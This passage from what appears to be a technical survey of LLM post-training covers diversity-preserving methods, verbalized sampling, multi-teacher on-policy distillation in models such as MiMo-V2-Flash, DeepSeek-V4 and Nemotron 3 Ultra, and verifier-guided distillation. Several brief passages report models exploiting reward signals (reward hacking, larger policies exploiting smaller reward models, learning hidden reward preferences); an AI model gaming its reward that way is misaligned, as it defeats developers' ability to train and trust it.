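"Diverse Preference Optimization" tested its method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by asking for invented people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The original model named more than 10 percent of them "Astrid". The method produced up to 30 percent more variety than the original model and 45.6 percent more than direct preference optimization (DPO) with freshly sampled pairs. The gain over DPO is larger partly because DPO had reduced the original model's variety. The best version of the method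 chose its training pairs by how often each name, city or job appeared, which is close to what the test counted. For stories, the paper reports 74.6 percent more variety with similar win rates.

A developer may instead want to set the mix of views directly. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty for departing from a mix the developer must choose. The penalty shifts the balance between viewpoints without changing the relative probability of responses that express the same viewpoint. If ordinary training would give a 98 to 2 split and the developer wants 60 to 40, a penalty that weights the two splits equally gives about 90 to 10. In two small experiments, the method moved the model's views closer to the chosen mix on one value while the model was learning to favour one side of another value.

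### Asking for several answers

Verbalized sampling needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. The idea is that the most typical response to a request for one joke is a familiar joke, while the most typical response to a request for a distribution contains several. The table shows variety in meaning on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged across several commercial and open models.

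| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but a plain request for five answers produced 59 to 89 percent of that gain. Human ratings showed a slightly different pattern. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For stories, the figures were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, so the probabilities seemed to matter more for stories. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as smaller ones.

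Other researchers found no overall advantage in asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured what share of the possible answers to simple questions a model could list. With up to 100 answers, a plain request for all answers reached 92.4 percent coverage with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8 percent with GPT-4o. The original verbalized-sampling prompt reached 89.3 and 77.6 percent, respectively. It is therefore probably better to start by asking for a list, and to ask for probabilities only if the results are still too similar.

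*Verbalized Sampling* reports that the method recovered 66.8 percent of the pretrained model's variety in one experiment. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone, but their test only removed the reasoning, and each response was still a separate answer to the same request. A model writing a list can avoid repeating its earlier answers because they are in its context. Much of the variety evidently survives post-training, even though separate requests rarely produce it.

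### Patterns that surface measures miss

A method for preserving variety can succeed on the usual measures and leave deeper patterns unchanged. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, found that the way stories open and the rise and fall of their emotional tone became more uniform even under training methods designed to preserve variety. The paper traces this to preferences hidden in the training signal, which the model learned to exploit. For instance, if a reward slightly favours stories that begin with a description of the weather, a method that rewards unusual words can make those descriptions more varied while every story still begins with one.

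## Combining the three signals in one model

An assistant has to solve problems, follow instructions and write well, so developers usually train it on all three signals. They have to choose an order, because a later stage can undo part of what the model learned in an earlier one. Until 2025, most published recipes trained one model in a series of stages. Several of the main recipes of 2026 instead train many specialist models and distil them into one.

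### From three steps to many stages

Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace published recipes back to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF.

| Model | Date | Order of training |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | SFT on human demonstrations, then RLHF with PPO |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds, each with SFT on responses that a reward model selected, then DPO |
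| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | SFT, RLVR on reasoning, SFT on selected responses, then reinforcement learning with checks and preferences |

Tülu 3 introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) and applied the method last, after preference training. DeepSeek-R1 used RLVR earlier, as the main source of the model's skill, and added preference rewards only near the end to limit reward hacking. Both orders worked, so neither is essential.

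### How one kind of training disturbs another

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes four stages of post-training for Alibaba's large Qwen3 models. The first was a deliberately small amount of SFT on long reasoning, and the second was GRPO on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. In the largest model, 170 steps of GRPO raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 70.1 to 85.1 percent. The third stage used SFT to teach the models to answer with or without reasoning, and the fourth, a general reinforcement learning stage, added the preference reward.

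That general stage improved Qwen3-32B's answers to general requests and lowered its AIME 2024 accuracy by only half a point. Accuracy had fallen further during the preceding SFT stage, even though the developers had tried to protect it by having the model write its own reasoning examples. SFT, like training on preference rewards, can therefore erode mathematical skill.

Training on every task at once avoids this problem of order but makes the tasks compete. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, explains that each added domain leaves fewer examples of the others in a batch. NVIDIA's mixed RLVR run used batches of 512 prompts with 16 responses each, or 8,192 responses in total. An even split among the 15 or so domains that the report lists would give each about 34 prompts. The weaker signal for each domain also makes it harder to keep the domains in balance.

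### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) separates learning a skill from combining it with others. The basic procedure is as follows:

1. Developers train a general model with SFT.
2. They make several copies and train each with reinforcement learning in one domain, using whichever reward suits it.
3. They freeze these specialists and return to the general model, which becomes the student.
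4. The student answers prompts from all the domains.
5. The specialist for each prompt's domain reads the response and computes a probability for every token, and the student updates towards it.

The advantage of each token is calculated as in ordinary OPD, except that the teacher depends on the prompt. A mathematics specialist may have learned from a checker and a chat specialist from a preference reward, but both guide the student through token probabilities. Developers don't have to decide how many points of helpfulness are worth one passed test, though they still have to choose what share of the prompts each domain gets.

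The specialists can also train in parallel, so separate teams can work on separate domains. If one run fails, only that specialist has to be retrained. Lambert and Timbers cite this organisational advantage as one reason the method has spread, so its popularity is only partly evidence that it produces better models.

### MiMo-V2-Flash

Lambert and Timbers credit MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, with introducing MOPD in January 2026. Its specialists covered search, coding, other tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. The developers used programs and an AI judge together to score checkable tasks, and rubrics to score helpfulness and safety. Where no specialist outperformed the student, a frozen copy of the student could serve as the teacher to discourage change. The table gives results from the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

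| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (own copy) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (own copy) | 86.2 |

The student matched or nearly matched its specialists in mathematics and programming, but it gained only a third of the available improvement in web research. Its creative writing score fell by almost 4 points, even though the best teacher for that test was an earlier version of itself. Distillation in other domains probably changed how the model wrote, so MOPD reduces interference but does not eliminate it.

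Distillation alone does not easily explain the scores that exceeded the teachers'. By default, the developers added a multiple of the ordinary GRPO advantage to the teacher's signal, so the student also learned directly from whether its answers were correct. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that the successor, MiMo-V2.5, does the same so that no single teacher limits the student.

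### A controlled comparison of ways to combine skills

In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test of the method on a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. They trained it with SFT, then made specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They compared MOPD with five other ways to get all three skills into one model. The last column shows what share of the gap between the SFT model and the specialists each method closed, averaged over the three domains.

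| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | IFEval | SWE-bench Verified | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 84.2 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Specialists | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 95.5 | 51.2 | 100% |
| MOPD | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 93.8 | 50.4 | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 52.7 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 94.6 | 48.8 | 88% |
| Adding the specialists' parameter changes | 49.4 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 95.8 | 48.8 | 86% |
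| SFT on the specialists' responses | 51.6 | 63.4 | 81.0 | 93.4 | 45.8 | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 48.5 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 95.8 | 47.8 | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 47.8 | 59.6 | 53.7 | 88.8 | 39.6 | 33% |

Ma and colleagues trained a model on one domain after another and observed interference directly. Accuracy in mathematics, the second domain, fell while the model was learning software engineering. They tried only one order, so another might have done better.

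MOPD outscored mixed reinforcement learning by only 0.2 points in mathematics, 1.1 in instruction following and 1.6 in software engineering. The researchers ran each of the 500 software tasks once, so the 1.6-point lead is a difference of eight tasks.

Once the specialists were trained, MOPD matched them with about 25,000 responses in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, whereas mixed training needed 150,000 to 180,000 per domain to come close. But each specialist had already trained on about as many responses as mixed training used per domain, so the whole procedure did not reduce the total.

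The specialists' shared origin was essential. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much stronger model from outside the experiment, the student's score on AIME 2026 fell to 51.6 percent, below its starting score. In a version that compared the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the score dropped below 1 percent. The other two domains were largely unaffected. The result fits the earlier finding that a teacher's own score poorly predicts how well it teaches.

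In a second round, the researchers trained new specialists in mathematics and instruction following from the distilled model, then distilled again. This raised the share of the gap closed from 94 to 99 percent.

### DeepSeek-V4

For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-AI distilled six specialist models through SFT and then ran GRPO on mixed tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the mixed GRPO run entirely with distillation from more than ten specialists, each trained with SFT and GRPO. Some specialists reason for longer than others, so the final model can offer several levels of reasoning effort.

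The developers also gave up separate reward models for tasks that a program cannot check. The policy itself judges responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. *DeepSeek-V4* credits this design with robust scores from few human annotations. Because the policy and its judge are the same model, they may share blind spots.

According to the report, the new method avoids the losses that often come with mixed reinforcement learning or merged parameters. But its description of the method does not compare the new stage with the old one, so Ma and colleagues' smaller experiment remains the better evidence for that claim.

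Laboratories also disagree about how much of the teacher's distribution to use. DeepSeek-AI compares the full vocabulary because it considers the sampled-token version noisy and often unstable. To save memory, it stores the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recomputes the probabilities when needed. In NVIDIA's preliminary experiments, broader comparisons did worse than sampled tokens on some agent tasks. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes using forward KL over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, with the rest grouped together.

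### Nemotron 3 Ultra

NVIDIA kept the mixed RLVR run and added MOPD after it. MOPD used more than ten teachers over two rounds, and some second-round teachers started from the first round's student. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives scores after every stage, which few reports do.

| Test | SFT | Mixed RLVR | First MOPD | Second MOPD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
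| GDPval (office work) | 23.2 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63.5 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| BrowseComp | 14.3 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 85.5 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| HLE (difficult expert questions) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

NVIDIA used preference rewards mainly to train the chat teacher. It noticed that larger policies were better at exploiting a smaller reward model, so it built the reward model from Ultra. It then repeated RLHF several times, collecting data on the weaknesses it found after each round. NVIDIA trained the teacher for instruction following and factual accuracy with both checks and preference rewards, because training on the checks alone risked overfitting to them.

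Many of the teachers had gone through their own SFT, so they reasoned differently from the student. NVIDIA dealt with this by briefly training the student on the teachers' SFT data before distillation.

| Test | Student | MOPD without warm-up | MOPD with warm-up | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| HLE | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

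The warm-up made a large difference on the two agent tasks. NVIDIA attributes this to the warm-up moving the student's responses closer to ones the teachers could judge well. But the SFT data may have taught the student the tasks directly, and the comparison doesn't include a score for the student after the warm-up alone.

HLE scores barely changed in either case. The reasoning teacher had been trained on many DeepSeek-V4-Pro solutions that the student had not been trained on. Like ordinary OPD, MOPD therefore has difficulty teaching reasoning that the student rarely produces.

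NVIDIA does not use MOPD in every model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two models that the company released together, of which only Super was trained with MOPD. Super went through two MOPD stages and used a copy of itself as an anchor for 10 percent of the training.

### Recipes without a final distillation from specialists

Lambert and Timbers describe three other models from the first half of 2026 whose developers combined skills differently:

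- Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 began with three specialists trained by reinforcement learning. SFT on their responses combined them into one model, which then had a final run of reinforcement learning.
- Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI, went from SFT on text to joint reinforcement learning on text and images, covering coding, reasoning and agent tasks together.
- GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use, with distillation between stages.

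MAI-Thinking-1 uses distillation before a final reinforcement learning run, whereas MiMo-V2-Flash uses it as the last step. A final reinforcement learning run can correct mistakes that the specialists passed on, but it also exposes the model to interference again. Lambert cites another hybrid, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, which trains on domains in sequence and adds multi-teacher distillation during that sequence.

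### What the choice of recipe reveals

These recipes describe what laboratories chose to do, but they rarely isolate the effect of one signal. MiMo-V2-Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 differ in size, pretraining, prompts and amount of reinforcement learning, so comparing their final scores cannot show which order is best.

NVIDIA's stage-by-stage scores are more useful, but they show only that MOPD added skill after mixed RLVR, not whether the mixed run was necessary. MiMo-V2-Flash had no mixed RLVR stage, and DeepSeek-AI removed its own. A direct test would start every recipe from the same SFT model and give each the same total compute, including the compute for specialists. Ma and colleagues came closest to this test, but they compared ways of combining skills without varying the signals the model learned from.

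There is even less direct evidence about where preference training should go. Tülu 3 puts it before training with verifiable rewards, Qwen3 puts it last, and Nemotron 3 Ultra does it mostly in a specialist model. Developers have practical reasons for each choice. A run that swapped the two stages while keeping the data fixed would help show whether the order itself matters.

### Checking the teacher's advice

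Developers can also combine a teacher and a checker within a single update. The simplest way is to add their advantages, as Xiaomi does, but in smaller experiments this made little difference. In *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that adding GRPO to OPD changed a 4-billion-parameter student's average on six mathematics tests from 47.8 to 47.7 percent.

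One problem is that the two signals can oppose each other. OPD can lower the probability of a token in a correct response because the teacher would have phrased it differently, and raise the probability of a token in a wrong one. Lin and colleagues' method, OPDVR, drops the teacher's signal for a token whenever it conflicts with the checker:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} \max\left(0,\ \log \dfrac{\pi_{\text{te}}}{\pi_\theta}\right) & \text{if the response is correct} \\[2ex] \min\left(0,\ \log \dfrac{\pi_{\text{te}}}{\pi_\theta}\right) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

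The table applies this rule to two responses to the shop question, with invented probabilities.

| Response | Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage in OPD | Advantage in OPDVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, ends in $75 | "$60" | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Correct, ends in $75 | "then" | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Wrong, ends in $80 | "cancel" | 0.50 | 0.01 | −3.91 | −3.91 |
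| Wrong, ends in $80 | "$80" | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 | 0 |

In the correct response, the student keeps its preference for "then", which did no harm. In the wrong response, the teacher can still penalize the mistaken "cancel", but it no longer encourages the "$80" that follows from it. The drawback of the rule is that a wrong response may contain good steps that the teacher can no longer encourage, and a correct one may contain bad steps that it can no longer penalize.

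The rule set the advantage to zero for 40 to 50 percent of tokens throughout training. It raised the 4-billion-parameter student's average from 47.8 percent with plain OPD to 49.1 percent, and a 1.7-billion-parameter student's from 20.9 to 22.8 percent. When Lin and colleagues reversed the rule and kept only the conflicting tokens, the larger student scored 44.6 percent. The gain therefore depends on which tokens the rule drops, not just how many.

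### Adjusting how far to follow the teacher

Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, use the checker to decide how strongly to follow the teacher on each prompt. Their method, VOPD, samples four responses and calculates two numbers for each. One is the checker's reward, and the other is $\log(\pi_{\text{te}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the whole response, which is higher when the teacher favours the response more than the student's original model did. The correlation between the two, $c$, runs from −1 to 1. The student's target is then

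$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{te}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{1 + 0.25c}$$

This is the reward extrapolation described earlier, with a strength that varies by prompt. Suppose the checker accepts two of the four responses, which have log-ratios of 4 and 2, and rejects the other two, which have log-ratios of 2 and 0. The correlation is about 0.71, so the exponent is 1.18 and the target lies slightly beyond the teacher. If the teacher had favoured the wrong responses by the same amounts, the exponent would be 0.82 and the target would fall short of the teacher.

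OPDVR uses correctness to filter the tokens that the student wrote. VOPD applies one strength to all the responses to a prompt, and it can also adjust the probabilities of tokens that the student did not write. However, VOPD never discards the teacher's signal entirely. Even with $c=-1$, the exponent is 0.75, so the student still moves most of the way towards the teacher.

| Method | 4B student, average of eight mathematics tests | 1.7B student |
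|---|---|---|
| OPD | 64.7 | 50.9 |
| OPD plus GRPO | 64.8 | 51.0 |
| Fixed extrapolation, exponent 1.25 | 65.3 | 52.3 |
| VOPD | 66.4 | 53.3 |

VOPD beat plain OPD by 1.7 points with the larger student and 2.4 points with the smaller one. Part of this gain came from extrapolation alone, which needs no checker. If all four responses to a prompt are correct or all are wrong, the correlation is undefined, and VOPD defaults to an exponent of 1.25. With the smaller student, this happened for about 65 percent of prompts, so the checker influenced only about a third of them.

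Shi and colleagues did not test OPDVR, and the two papers used different teachers, so we can't tell from their scores which method is better. Both papers tested only Qwen3 students on mathematics. VOPD also needs a frozen reference model in memory.

*Reward-Aligned Distillation* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) estimates more directly how useful the teacher's signal is for each token. The method takes a trial step of distillation, has the resulting student write new responses, and checks them. It then calculates how changing the weight on each token's signal would have changed the reward, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Finally, it undoes the trial step and updates the student with the adjusted weights. These can be negative, which pushes the student away from the teacher.

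Chen and colleagues' method needs twice as many responses per update, so they gave competing methods twice as many updates. This equalized the number of responses but not total compute, because their method also has to calculate the effect of every token's weight. On six mathematics contests, it beat the best competing method by 6.5 points with Qwen3-1.7B and 2.5 points with a 4-billion-parameter model. It also led by 6.4 points in programming with OLMo3-7B-Instruct, so its benefit is not limited to Qwen models.
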